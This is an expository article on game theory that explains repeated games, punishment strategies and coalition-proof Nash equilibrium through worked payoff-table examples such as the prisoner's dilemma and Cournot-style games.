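# Coalition-Proof Equilibrium in Repeated Games: Deterring Group Deviations by Punishing One Member

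## Repeated games, punishment and the problem of group deviations

In a repeated game, the same players face the same decision over and over, and each can see what the others did before choosing again. Firms that set prices every month play such a game, as do countries that share a fishery. Repetition makes threats possible, so a player who would cheat in a single encounter may hold back for fear of what the others will do next time. Most of the theory deals with threats against one cheat at a time. Coalition-proof equilibrium has a harder requirement, that no group of players should gain by cheating together. Nearly all the tools for studying it come from the theory of individual cheating, so that theory has to come first.

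### The stage game and the repeated game

The stage game is the game that the players play once in each period. It consists of players numbered 1 to n, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff vᵢ(a) to each player i from every action profile a (a list of one action per player). The standard example from here on is a prisoner's dilemma from *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu, 2026). Two players each choose E, which one can read as effort, or S, for shirking. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

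| | Player 2: E | Player 2: S |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: E** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player 1: S** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each player gets one unit more from S than from E, whatever the other player does. In a single encounter, both therefore shirk and get 0, although EE would have given each of them 2. SS is the only Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning the only profile from which neither player gains by changing action alone.

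Now suppose the players meet in periods t = 0, 1, 2, … and observe everything that happens. A history is the record of play up to the start of some period. A plan assigns an action profile to every possible history, including histories that arise only if somebody breaks the plan. Those histories may never occur, but what the plan prescribes at them serves as the threat against breaking it. A path is an infinite sequence of action profiles, and the continuation of a plan at a history is the play that the plan prescribes from there onward.

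To compare paths, players need a way of adding up payoffs over time. If the path is a₀, a₁, a₂, …, player i's normalised discounted payoff is

Uᵢ = (1 − δ) Σ δᵗ vᵢ(aₜ), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1 and is the weight a player puts on next period's payoff relative to this period's. Benoît and Krishna (1998) note in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* that δ can also be read as the probability that the game continues for another period. The factor (1 − δ) in front only rescales payoffs, so that a player who gets 2 in every period has a payoff of exactly 2, and payoffs in the repeated game can be compared directly with those in the table. It also splits any payoff into today's payoff, with weight 1 − δ, and the continuation payoff, with weight δ, so at δ = 0.9 today's payoff has a weight of 0.1.

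Cooperation here depends on the game having no known final period. If both players knew that period 100 was the last, both would play S in it whatever had happened before. Neither could then be punished in period 100 for playing S in period 99, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Ray (2006) observes in *Repeated Games* that cooperation unravels in this way in any finitely repeated game whose stage game has a unique Nash equilibrium. If the stage game has several equilibria, some better than others, the players can make their choice among them in the last period depend on earlier conduct, so some cooperation is possible even with a known end.

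### Deterring a single player

A threat only works if the others would carry it out. Subgame perfect equilibrium therefore requires that no single player gain by deviating from the plan after any history, including histories that follow earlier deviations. A player might deviate in infinitely many periods, but with discounting it is enough to check deviations that last one period, after which the player returns to the plan. This is the one-shot deviation principle.

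The best-known plan for the prisoner's dilemma is grim trigger. The players choose EE until someone deviates, and SS forever after. Take a history without deviations. A player who complies gets 2 in every period, for a payoff of 2. A player who switches to S gets 3 today and 0 in every later period. Compliance is at least as good when

2 ≥ (1 − δ) · 3 + δ · 0,

which holds exactly when δ ≥ 1/3. After a deviation, the plan prescribes SS forever, for a payoff of 0. A player who tries E for one period gets −1 today and the same 0 afterwards, which is worse. No single player gains at either kind of history, so grim trigger is a subgame perfect equilibrium whenever δ is at least 1/3.

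Players must be more patient to sustain cooperation when the punishment is milder. In Ray's version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation still gives each player 2 and cheating on a cooperator still gives 3, but mutual defection gives 1 instead of 0. The condition becomes 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ, so players now need a δ of at least 1/2.

### How much a threat can achieve

There is a limit to how far the others can push a player down. Suppose that they choose their actions so as to hurt player i as much as possible, and that i responds as well as possible. The result is i's minmax payoff,

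mᵢ = min over a₋ᵢ of [ max over aᵢ of vᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ],

where a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of everyone except i. No equilibrium can give i less than mᵢ, because i could always respond to whatever the plan prescribes for the others, period by period, and collect at least mᵢ each time. In the prisoner's dilemma the minmax payoff is 0 for both players: against S, the best reply is S. Grim trigger therefore already uses the harshest punishment there is in this game.

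The folk theorem concerns everything above that floor. Let V be the set of payoff vectors that the players can reach by choosing some action profile or by averaging over several, either with a public lottery or by alternating between them over time. Suppose also that no two players have equivalent utilities, meaning that no player's payoff is always a positive multiple of another's plus a constant. Then:

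For every v in V with vᵢ > mᵢ for all i, there is a δ* < 1 such that, for every δ between δ* and 1, some subgame perfect equilibrium gives the players exactly v.

Informally, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the minmax payoff, including some unattractive ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players could choose SE a little less than two thirds of the time and EE the rest. Player 1 then averages close to 8/3 and player 2 barely more than 0, but a patient player 2 accepts this because the alternative is SS forever. The theorem shows which outcomes are possible but gives no reason to expect the good ones.

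The folk theorem developed in stages, as Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994) recount in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*. Friedman showed in 1971 that patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give everyone more than a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, by threatening to revert to that equilibrium permanently. Aumann and Shapley, and separately Rubinstein, showed that all feasible payoffs above the minmax can be sustained, but only for players who do not discount the future. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, then proved a version with discounting.

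Holding a deviator down to the minmax payoff may hurt the punishers more than the deviator, in which case they would rather not do it. Fudenberg and Maskin's solution for three or more players has the others minmax the deviator, player j, for a fixed number of periods, just long enough to wipe out the largest possible gain from deviating. Play then moves to a permanent path on which j gets somewhat less than under the original arrangement and each of the others gets a small bonus ε. A punisher who refuses to punish becomes the next target and loses the bonus for good. As δ approaches 1, the permanent loss of even a tiny ε outweighs any loss that lasts a fixed number of periods.

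This construction requires rewarding one player without rewarding another, which is impossible if the two have equivalent utilities. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example with three players and two actions, in which everyone gets 1 if all three choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different actions, so each minmax payoff is 0. Yet no subgame perfect equilibrium gives less than 1/4. However the three randomise, at least two of them play the same action with probability at least 1/2 each, so the remaining player can secure at least 1/4 today by choosing that action too. If w is the lowest equilibrium payoff, deterring that player requires w ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δw, and so w ≥ 1/4. The players cannot punish one of the three without punishing themselves equally. Abreu and colleagues showed that it is enough to assume that no two players have equivalent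 utilities, a weaker condition than Fudenberg and Maskin's.

### One punishment path for each player

A plan has to cover infinitely many histories, but it can do so with only n + 1 paths. In *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, Abreu (1988) proved that such a plan can sustain any path that some subgame perfect equilibrium can sustain. The list of paths, called a penal code, consists of a normal path x[0] and one punishment path x[i] for each player i. The players start on x[0]. Whenever player i alone deviates from whichever path they are on, they go to the beginning of x[i], regardless of the size of the deviation.

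Abreu shows that in games with discounting, each player has a worst subgame perfect equilibrium. In any equilibrium plan, the continuation after player i deviates is itself an equilibrium, so it gives i at least as much as i's worst one. Replacing that continuation with i's worst equilibrium doesn't change the payoff from complying, and it either lowers the payoff from deviating or leaves it unchanged. A player whom the old threat deterred is therefore still deterred. The same replacement works for every deviation by i, so one punishment path per player is enough. If i deviates during the punishment, the others restart it from the beginning.

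To check a penal code, one needs only the following inequality, for each player i and at every period of every path:

payoff to i from staying on the path ≥ (1 − δ) dᵢ(a) + δ Uᵢ(x[i]),

where a is the action profile due in that period and dᵢ(a) is the most that i can get today while the others stick to it. For grim trigger, x[0] is EE forever, and x[1] and x[2] are both SS forever.

Separate paths for separate players become useful when reverting to a stage equilibrium is not the worst available threat. Ray works through an example of Abreu's in which two firms choose low, medium or high output:

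| | Firm 2: L | Firm 2: M | Firm 2: H |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1: L** | 10, 10 | 3, 15 | 0, 7 |
| **Firm 1: M** | 15, 3 | 7, 7 | −4, 5 |
| **Firm 1: H** | 7, 0 | 5, −4 | −15, −15 |

The firms would like to stay at LL, but each can get 15 by switching to M. The threat of playing the stage equilibrium MM forever deters this if 10 ≥ 15(1 − δ) + 7δ, or δ ≥ 5/8. A harsher code has the offending firm produce L forever while the other produces H. The offender then gets 0 and has no better reply. The punishing firm gets 7 and could get 15 by switching to M, but it would then become the offender, so it keeps punishing if 7 ≥ 15(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 8/15. Staying at LL now requires only δ ≥ 1/3. The punisher's incentive is therefore the binding constraint, and the code satisfies it by treating the two firms differently, giving the punisher 7 and the offender 0.

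### When players can deviate together

None of these results covers deviations by several players at once. Fudenberg and Maskin assume that everyone ignores such deviations and continues as before, and Ray adopts the same convention for Abreu's plans. This is legitimate because in a Nash equilibrium each player considers deviating while the others do not. As Abreu and colleagues note in a footnote, only deviations by single players therefore need to be deterred.

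The core is a standard notion for one-shot games that takes groups into account. A coalition is any nonempty set of players. It has a profitable joint deviation from an action profile if its members can change their actions, with everyone else's held fixed, so that each member is strictly better off. The core is the set of outcomes from which no coalition has a profitable joint deviation. Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, credits Gillies with the first explicit definition and describes the core as the outcomes from which there is "no tendency to move away".

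The core can easily be empty, as it is in the prisoner's dilemma when the game is played only once. From EE, either player gains by shirking alone. From ES or SE, the player making the effort gains by stopping. At SS, neither player gains by deviating alone, but together they can move to EE and get 2 each instead of 0.

Repeated play can deter individuals from deviating, and the natural hope is that it can also deter groups. Players who can talk before they act can plan to deviate together, and a rule that ignores joint deviations does nothing to stop them. For instance, two players in the SS phase of grim trigger would both rather return to EE. Although n players can form 2ⁿ − 1 different coalitions, a coalition acts only if every member agrees. To stop ten players from cheating together, it is enough that one of them would not gain, even if the other nine would do very well. Ali and Liu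 (2026), in *On Conservative Stable Standard of Behavior and Perfect Coalitional Equilibrium*, use this idea to extend Abreu's n + 1 paths from individuals to coalitions. This raises the questions of whether the remaining players can always find a member whom a threat would deter, and whether they will still want to carry out that threat when they can also act as a group.

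## Coalition-proof Nash equilibrium in one-shot games

To deter group deviations, one must first decide which of them matter, even when the players meet only once. If two players agree to change their actions together, no court can enforce the agreement, and each may be tempted to break it. One can guard against every such agreement, or only against those the players would keep.

### Strong equilibrium

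Aumann took the first course in 1959. Let a strategy be an action or a lottery over actions, and let a strategy profile σ list one strategy for each player. The profile σ is a strong equilibrium if no coalition has a profitable joint deviation from it. In symbols, there is no coalition C whose members could switch to strategies τ such that

vᵢ(τ, σ₋C) > vᵢ(σ) for every i in C,

where σ₋C stands for the unchanged strategies of everyone outside C, and vᵢ is now an expected payoff. This is the condition behind the core, extended to lotteries.

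Because the condition applies to coalitions of every size, from one player to all of them, a strong equilibrium must be a Nash equilibrium and must also be efficient, meaning that no other profile makes everybody better off. No profile in the prisoner's dilemma meets both requirements, for the same reason that its core is empty: a single player would deviate from any profile but SS, and the pair would deviate from SS to EE. Randomizing doesn't help, because a player who sometimes plays E would do better by always playing S. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026) prove in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* that the game has no strong equilibrium even if the players can use a joint lottery over action profiles.

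It is odd to treat the pair's move to EE as a threat to SS, because the move would not last. Each player would shirk as soon as the other agreed to make the effort. Xue (1996), in *Coalitional Stability in Strategic Situations*, argues that strong equilibrium implicitly lets the deviators sign a binding agreement. If they could do that, all the players could sign one too, and there would be no reason to look only at Nash equilibria.

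### The definition of coalition-proofness

*Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) considers players who can discuss their strategies freely but cannot make binding commitments. *Cooperation and Competition when Bidding for Complex Projects* (2014) illustrates the idea with players who talk in a room and then leave one at a time. Players who have left can no longer change their strategies, but those still inside can keep talking and revise their plans together. An agreement is safe if it survives this process.

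The formal definition uses induction on the number of players. When the strategies σ₋C of everyone outside a coalition C are fixed, the members of C face a smaller game among themselves, called the reduced game for C.

1. In a game with one player, a strategy is a coalition-proof Nash equilibrium (CPNE) if it maximises that player's payoff.
2. Take a game with n > 1 players, and suppose that the definition already covers every game with fewer players.
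   - A profile σ is *self-enforcing* if, for every coalition C smaller than the set of all players, the strategies that σ gives to C's members are a CPNE of the reduced game for C.
   - A profile σ is a *CPNE* if it is self-enforcing and no other self-enforcing profile gives every player strictly more.

The final comparison applies to the coalition of all players, which may move only to another self-enforcing profile. Smaller coalitions face the same restriction in their reduced games. Ali and Liu apply the definition to each period of a repeated game to obtain their perfect coalition-proof equilibrium.

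Keiding and Peleg (2002), in *Representation of effectivity functions in coalition proof Nash equilibrium*, give an equivalent definition that is often easier to use. Any profitable deviation by a single player is credible. A profitable joint deviation by a larger coalition is credible if no smaller coalition within it has a credible deviation from the result. A CPNE is a profile from which no coalition has a credible deviation. So every strong equilibrium is a CPNE, and every CPNE is a Nash equilibrium. Keiding and Peleg accept that strong equilibrium would be the right notion if deviators could make binding agreements, since every joint improvement would then be a real threat.

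### Two players

In the prisoner's dilemma, the induction begins with the one-player reduced games. S is each player's best strategy whatever the other does, so it is the only CPNE of either reduced game. Both players must therefore play S in any self-enforcing profile. The last step compares the self-enforcing profiles with one another, and since SS is the only one, it is the unique CPNE. EE would give both players more, but it is excluded from the comparison because it isn't self-enforcing.

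In any two-player game, the only coalitions smaller than the full group are single players, so the self-enforcing profiles are exactly the Nash equilibria. A CPNE is therefore a Nash equilibrium such that no other Nash equilibrium makes both players better off. For example, if two players get 1 each when both choose their first action and 0 otherwise, both choosing the second action is a Nash equilibrium but not a CPNE. If the players disagree about which of two equilibria is better, neither equilibrium rules out the other.

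Selecting the better equilibrium is not always as sensible as it sounds. Shinohara (2009), in *Coalition-proof Nash Equilibrium of Aggregative Games*, recalls an example of Peleg's, which looks like this with numbers filled in:

| | Player 2: first | Player 2: second |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: first** | 2, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Player 1: second** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the unique CPNE, both players choose their first action and get 2 each. But the second action is never worse for either player, and it is strictly better if the other player also chooses it. If each had even a slight doubt that the other would choose the first action, both would switch and get 1 each. Coalition-proofness protects against agreements to deviate, but not against this kind of doubt.

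### A pair that cannot trust one of its members

With three players, a pair may have a profitable deviation that one of the two would then spoil. Xue (1999), in *Negotiation-Proof Nash Equilibrium*, discusses such a game, due to Chwe. Player 3 chooses between A and B. These are the payoffs when player 3 chooses B, in the order of players 1, 2 and 3:

| | Player 2: Left | Player 2: Centre | Player 2: Right |
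|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Up** | 0, 5, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 4, 4, 0 |
| **Player 1: Middle** | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Down** | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 0 |

If player 3 chooses A, everyone gets 1 at Up and Left and 0 everywhere else. The unique CPNE is Middle, Centre and B, where each player gets 2. Players 1 and 2 would both prefer Down and Right, where they get 3 each at player 3's expense. But once player 2 has agreed to play Right, player 1 does better by playing Up and getting 4, so the deviation is not credible. The pair can't agree on Up and Right from the start either, because player 2 would then switch to Left to get 5, leaving player 1 with 0.

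Chwe used the game to criticise the definition. Player 1's betrayal, from Down to Up, also raises player 2's payoff from 3 to 4. A player 2 who foresaw it should be more willing to join the deviation, yet under the definition the betrayal is why the deviation fails. The charge of myopia is fair as a criticism of the reasoning, but it doesn't change the answer in this game, because player 2 can betray in turn at Up and Right. Xue's notion, in which players look ahead along the whole sequence of moves, also selects Middle, Centre and B.

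### Deviators and outsiders

Player 2's further deviation does not count under the definition, because after player 1 deviates alone, only player 1 may move again. In general, only a subset of the current deviators may deviate further. Outsiders cannot join a deviator or respond on their own. Xue's next game shows what this nestedness restriction excludes. Player 1 chooses Up or Down, player 2 chooses Left or Right, and player 3 chooses A or B.

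| | Left, A | Right, A | Left, B | Right, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 2, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 4, 1 |

(Up, Left, A) is a Nash equilibrium but not a CPNE. Players 1 and 2 can move together to Down and Right and get 3 each, and neither would then want to deviate alone. But player 3 would then prefer to play B, which gives player 1 only 1 instead of the original 2. If player 1 expects that reply, player 1 will not join the deviation. Xue therefore regards (Up, Left, A) as stable, alongside the only CPNE in pure strategies, (Down, Right, B).

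Whether player 3 can reply depends on what player 3 knows. If moves are simultaneous and player 3 never hears of the pair's agreement, player 3 has no reason to abandon A, and each member of the pair gets 3. Xue himself describes the process behind CPNE as one in which the deviators leave the negotiations and never approach the others again. The definition rightly excludes player 3's reply when deals are secret, but it is much harder to defend if players announce their plans to everyone before acting.

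Joseph Greenberg made the restriction explicit in 1989 by giving an equivalent definition of CPNE. It uses pairs of a coalition and a profile, where one pair can overturn another only if its coalition is contained in the other's. A set of pairs is stable if no pair in the set overturns another and every pair outside it is overturned by one inside. The CPNE are the profiles that a stable set pairs with the coalition of all players. Greenberg also studied open negotiations, in which any coalition may object to any proposal. The stable outcomes of these negotiations need not be Nash equilibria, so the players might need binding contracts.

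In 1993, Chakravorti and Kahn took an intermediate approach, allowing some of the deviators to recruit outsiders. A recruit may not know what the deviators have already agreed to, and so has reason to be suspicious. Chakravorti and Kahn let outsiders join only if any action of the enlarged group that would hurt a recruit would also hurt one of the recruiters. Nestedness avoids such complications. It also makes the induction possible, because each round of deviations involves fewer players than the last, so the process has to end.

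The dispute makes no difference in one important class of games. Suppose several firms choose quantities of the same product. Each firm is worse off when the others produce more, and has less reason to expand when they do. Start from a Nash equilibrium, and let some of the firms change their quantities together so that all of them gain. Each member can gain only if the other members produce less in total, so the group's combined output must fall, and at least one member must have cut its own. That firm now faces less competition and strictly prefers its old quantity to the reduced one, so it would abandon the agreement. Shinohara uses this argument to show that every Nash equilibrium in pure strategies is coalition-proof in such games. The same equilibria remain whichever coalitions are allowed to form, and a notion based on farsighted players also selects them. Voluntary contributions to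 a public good work in a similar way.

### Correlated play

A second objection is that the original definition lets players randomise only independently of one another. Players who can talk beforehand could toss a coin together and act on the result. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, use a three-player version of matching pennies to show that this restriction matters. Each player chooses heads or tails. If all three match, players 1 and 2 win a penny each and player 3 loses two. Otherwise, players 1 and 2 lose a penny each and player 3 wins two.

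The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, players 1 and 2 choose the same face and player 3 chooses the opposite one, so players 1 and 2 get −1 each. If both switch to player 3's face, they get 1 each. That is the most they can ever get, so neither will break the agreement. In the third equilibrium, each player tosses a separate coin. All three faces then match a quarter of the time, which gives players 1 and 2 an average of −1/2. If both choose heads instead, they match player 3 half the time and get 0 on average. Neither can improve on that alone, so this deviation is credible as well. Since players 1 and 2 have a credible deviation from every Nash equilibrium, the game has no CPNE.

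Moreno and Wooders fix this by letting the players agree on any joint lottery. In effect, a mediator draws an action profile and privately tells each player what to do. A coalition deviates by replacing its members' instructions with a joint lottery of its own, and the test of credibility is the same as before. In matching pennies, players 1 and 2 now both play the result of one coin toss, while player 3 plays the result of a separate toss. Everyone gets 0 on average. Players 1 and 2 cannot do better against player 3's coin, either alone or together, and player 3 is indifferent between heads and tails. A coalition that includes player 3 cannot make all its members better off, because player 3 gains only what the other two lose. This agreement is the game's unique coalition-proof correlated equilibrium.

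Joint lotteries can destroy a coalition-proof equilibrium as well as create one, because they also give deviators more possible agreements. Moreno and Wooders describe two firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. Each gets −2 if both enter and 0 if neither does. If only one enters, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. If each enters independently with probability 1/2, both expect −1/2, and this is a CPNE because every other Nash equilibrium leaves one firm with −1. Now suppose the firms first announce their intentions, and act on the announcements whenever exactly one says it will enter. In the equilibrium that Moreno and Wooders calculate, both expected payoffs rise to −5/16. The firms would agree to that instead, so independent randomising is no longer coalition-proof.

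Once a mediator gives private instructions, it matters whether coalitions form before or after the players receive them. Consider the game of chicken:

| | Player 2: L | Player 2: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: T** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Player 1: B** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A lottery that gives probability 1/3 to each cell except the last pays each player 5 on average. Another, with probability 1/2 on the first cell and 1/4 on each of the two unequal ones, pays 5.25. Players who talk before the draw would all choose the second lottery, so the first is not coalition-proof under Moreno and Wooders's definition. Under Einy and Peleg's earlier definition, from 1995, players consider deviating only after the draw, and only in ways that help every member whatever the instructions were. Player 1, when told to play B, already expects 7, the highest payoff in the game, and will not agree to any change, so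 the first lottery is coalition-proof under this definition.

In *Correlated Equilibria, Incomplete Information and Coalitional Deviations*, Bloch and Dutta (2008) also have coalitions form after the draw, but they ask whether members would believe each other's reports of their instructions. Under their definition, a player's agreement to a deviation must be evidence of that player's instructions. A player with different instructions, who could have lied to join, must therefore prefer to stay with the original plan. This definition can account for deviations that players would want only under some instructions, but it has a drawback.

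### When no equilibrium exists

Keiding and Peleg state that, under the original definition, a two-player game has a CPNE whenever the payoffs are continuous, the strategy sets are compact, and a Nash equilibrium exists. Moreno and Wooders's version also always exists for two players. Bloch and Dutta show that forming coalitions after the draw can destroy this guarantee. In their example, the Nash equilibrium with the highest payoffs gives each player 2, and a joint lottery gives each 2.5 on average, so the players would leave the equilibrium for the lottery. But the lottery sometimes selects a profile that pays 1 each, and both players would then rather return to the equilibrium, so no agreement is safe from both deviations. Bloch and Dutta prove existence for games that can be solved by repeatedly discarding strictly dominated strategies, and for a class of games with two actions per player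 in which each player benefits when others choose the same action.

With three players, a CPNE may fail to exist even with joint lotteries and coalitions that form before the draw. Moreno and Wooders take their example from Einy and Peleg. Each pair of players has a way to secure 3 for one of them and 2 for the other, leaving the third with 0:

| Pair that acts together | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
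|---|---|---|---|
| Players 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Players 2 and 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Players 1 and 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The payoffs never add up to more than 5, so whoever is worst off gets at most 5/3. Suppose this is player 1. By joining player 3, player 1 gets 2 for certain. Player 3 gets 3, up from at most 13/5 in any correlated equilibrium in which player 1 does worst. Player 3 has no reason to deviate further, since 3 is the highest payoff in the game. Player 1 could get 3 by switching actions again, but only if player 2 happens to have chosen the right action, and Moreno and Wooders calculate that this gamble is worth at most 5/3. The pair's deviation is therefore credible. The same argument applies whichever player is worst off, so every agreement has a pair that would upset it. Each player belongs to two possible pairs, and a deal that satisfies one pair gives somebody a reason to join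 the other.

Ambrus (2006), in *Coalitional Rationalizability*, considers non-existence serious enough to cast doubt on the predictions of CPNE even in games that have one. In one of the paper's examples, three players vote on how to divide a dollar, and any division with at least two votes takes effect. Each player also receives an extra $100 if all three vote for divisions that give everyone at least 25 cents. The players have an overwhelming common interest in voting for such divisions, yet the game has no CPNE because they can always disagree over how to divide the rest of the dollar. Ambrus proposes that groups agree only on which strategies to avoid. The set of remaining strategies is never empty, and in this game it excludes votes that would give anyone less than 25 cents, but in other games it may leave many possible outcomes.

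Another approach is to allow coalitions some gain from deviating but keep it as small as possible. Liu and colleagues look for the joint lottery that minimises the largest average gain per member available to any coalition. Such a lottery always exists. In the prisoner's dilemma, the pair gains 2 each by leaving SS, while a single player gains 1 by leaving EE. If the players choose EE with probability 2/3 and SS with probability 1/3, a single player who always shirks gains 2/3 on average, and so does each member of a pair that always plays EE. No other lottery makes the largest gain smaller. This measure ranks agreements by how tempting they are to break, but it counts the pair's move to EE as a real temptation, even though the weakness of that very move led Bernheim and colleagues to their definition.

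Moreno and Wooders give a condition that guarantees a CPNE exists. Suppose we repeatedly eliminate strictly dominated actions until no more can be eliminated. If one surviving profile is at least as good for every player as every other surviving profile, it is a CPNE. So a game in which only one profile survives, such as the prisoner's dilemma, has a CPNE.

A coalition-proof equilibrium may again fail to exist when players have private information. Moreno and Wooders extend their definition to this case, letting the members of a coalition coordinate both their reports to the mediator and their actions. Existence is again guaranteed with two players but not with more. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) studies games in which an informed party decides what to reveal. In these games, a coalition-proof equilibrium always exists if the private information can take only two values, but may fail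 to exist with three.

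## Why coalition-proofness is hard to extend to games played over time

The induction behind CPNE ends because the deviating groups keep getting smaller. If the same people play again tomorrow, a group that deviates today also has to consider what will happen then. Any group can form tomorrow, including one that mixes today's deviators with the players they cheated, so the groups no longer have to keep shrinking.

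### The missing last period

Bernheim and colleagues extended CPNE to games of a fixed length in the same article that introduced it. They defined the extended concept, perfectly coalition-proof Nash equilibrium, by induction on both the number of players and the number of stages.

1. In a game with one player and one stage, a plan is perfectly coalition-proof if it maximises that player's payoff.
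2. Take any larger game, and suppose that the definition already covers every game that has fewer players or fewer stages, and no more of either.
   - A plan is *perfectly self-enforcing* if it meets two conditions. For every coalition smaller than the set of all players, the members' strategies must be perfectly coalition-proof in the game they play among themselves while everyone else keeps to the plan. After every history, the continuation must be perfectly coalition-proof in the shorter game that remains.
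   - A plan is *perfectly coalition-proof* if it is perfectly self-enforcing and no other perfectly self-enforcing plan gives every player strictly more.

In a repeated game with a known end, one can therefore start from the last period and work backwards. Suppose two players play the following game twice and add up their payoffs.

| | Player 2: C | Player 2: G | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
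| **Player 1: G** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: B** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

GG and BB are Nash equilibria of the stage game. CC is not, because a player who switches to G gets 5 instead of 4. In another equilibrium, each player randomises between G and B and gets an expected payoff of only 3/4.

A subgame perfect plan can still begin with CC. The players choose CC in the first period, then GG if both complied and BB if either didn't. A player who complies gets 4 + 3 = 7, while one who switches to G in the first period gets 5 + 1 = 6. No single player gains by deviating in the second period either, since GG and BB are both equilibria.

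Suppose the players can talk before the second period. Peleg (1992), in *On Perfectly Coalition-proof Nash Equilibria*, points out that players who face several equilibria have to meet and coordinate to choose one. Two players who meet after a deviation would be unlikely to settle on BB, which gives them 1 each, when GG is also an equilibrium and gives them 3 each. GG is the only CPNE of the last period, so a perfectly coalition-proof plan must prescribe it after every history. A player who switches to G in the first period then gets 5 + 3 = 8, which is more than 7, so CC can't be sustained in the first period. The players end up playing GG twice, for a total of 6 each, so being able to reach a sensible agreement in the second period leaves each of them 1 worse off.

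The threat of BB fails because it hurts both players, so both want to drop it. A threat that hurts only the deviator could survive. Replace B with two actions, X and Y, where XX gives payoffs of (5, 1), YY gives (1, 5), and any mismatch involving X or Y gives both players 0. If player 1 deviates from CC, the plan prescribes YY. Player 1 would like to switch to GG, but player 2 would lose 2 by agreeing. Player 1 gets 5 + 1 = 6 from deviating and 7 from complying, and the same holds for player 2 with XX as the threat. A perfectly coalition-proof plan can therefore include CC in the first period. *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria II* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1987) includes cooperation in finite-horizon games among its applications of these ideas.

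In the original game with B, adding more periods changes nothing. GG is certain in the last period, so cooperation unravels from the end, as it does in a prisoner's dilemma of known length.

The induction over stages starts from the last period, and an infinitely repeated game has none. After one period, the players face the same game they started with, with the same number of players and just as many periods left. To know which plans are coalition-proof today, we would already have to know which are coalition-proof tomorrow, which is the same question. Vartiainen (2011), in *Dynamic coalitional equilibrium*, discusses a similar "prediction problem" in theories of how coalitions form. Whether a deviation is profitable depends on which deviations will follow it, and there may be no final step to reason back from.

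One might hope to treat the endless game as the limit of longer and longer finite ones. In this example, that would give GG forever, and it would be a mistake. Consider a plan that prescribes CC and fines a deviator for one period. If player 1 deviates, player 1 must play C in the next period while player 2 plays G, and then both return to CC. If player 1 refuses to pay, the fine starts again. At the start of the fine, player 1's payoff is (1 − δ) · 0 + δ · 4 = 4δ. Two conditions have to hold:

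4 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ · 4δ, so that player 1 does not leave CC, and

4δ ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ · 4δ, so that player 1 pays the fine instead of playing G.

The first holds when δ ≥ 1/4 and the second when δ ≥ 3/4. While collecting the fine, player 2 gets 5, the highest payoff in the game, and so has no reason to let player 1 off. Patient players can therefore sustain CC in the endless game with a punishment they would not both agree to drop, but they cannot sustain CC in any finite version.

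Another way around the missing last period is to look for a self-consistent set of paths. No path in the set should give a group reason to switch to another path in the set, and every path outside it should give some group reason to leave that path. Geir Asheim extended perfectly coalition-proof equilibrium to infinite games along these lines in 1988. Because this test is circular, it can yield no answer or too many. Xue discusses a two-player game of Asheim's, with δ = 0.5, in which no set passes if the same set has to apply after every history. If the set may vary with history, at least four outcomes pass, including one that gives both players 3 in every period and another that gives both 0. Joseph Greenberg's version of the test, in which deviators fear the worst path that the set allows, is less prone to these problems. Ali and Liu prove that when groups can deviate, the largest set that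 passes it consists of the paths of their perfect coalitional equilibria.

### How long an agreement lasts

In a one-shot game, deviators agree on one action each. In a repeated game, they might agree on what to do today, on what to do until next year, or on a complete strategy for the rest of time. Aumann used complete strategies and defined a plan as a strong equilibrium of the repeated game if no coalition can make all its members better off by adopting other strategies for the entire game. Players outside the coalition keep following the plan, which may include reactions to the deviation. Ariel Rubinstein introduced strong perfect equilibrium, which must satisfy this condition after every history, not only at the start.

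Grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma is a strong equilibrium when δ is at least 1/3, because no single player gains by deviating and the pair cannot both do better than EE forever. But it is not strong perfect, because after a deviation it prescribes SS forever, and both players would gain by agreeing to return to EE for good. The one-period fine in the C, G and B game is strong perfect when δ ≥ 3/4. The pair can't improve on it while player 1 is being fined. Player 1's payoff plus four times player 2's is 20 both when they play CC and when player 1 plays C against G, and no other outcome gives more than 20, so any change that helps one player must hurt the other.

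A feasible payoff vector v is in the β-core of the one-shot game if, for every coalition C, the players outside C have a joint action or lottery such that, however C responds, at least one member i of C gets no more than vᵢ. Aumann proved in 1959 that these are exactly the payoffs that strong equilibria of the repeated game can give players who care only about their long-run average payoff. In these equilibria, if C deviates, the players outside it switch permanently to the joint action or lottery that limits C in this way. *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (Aumann 1960) recalls this result as the starting point for later work.

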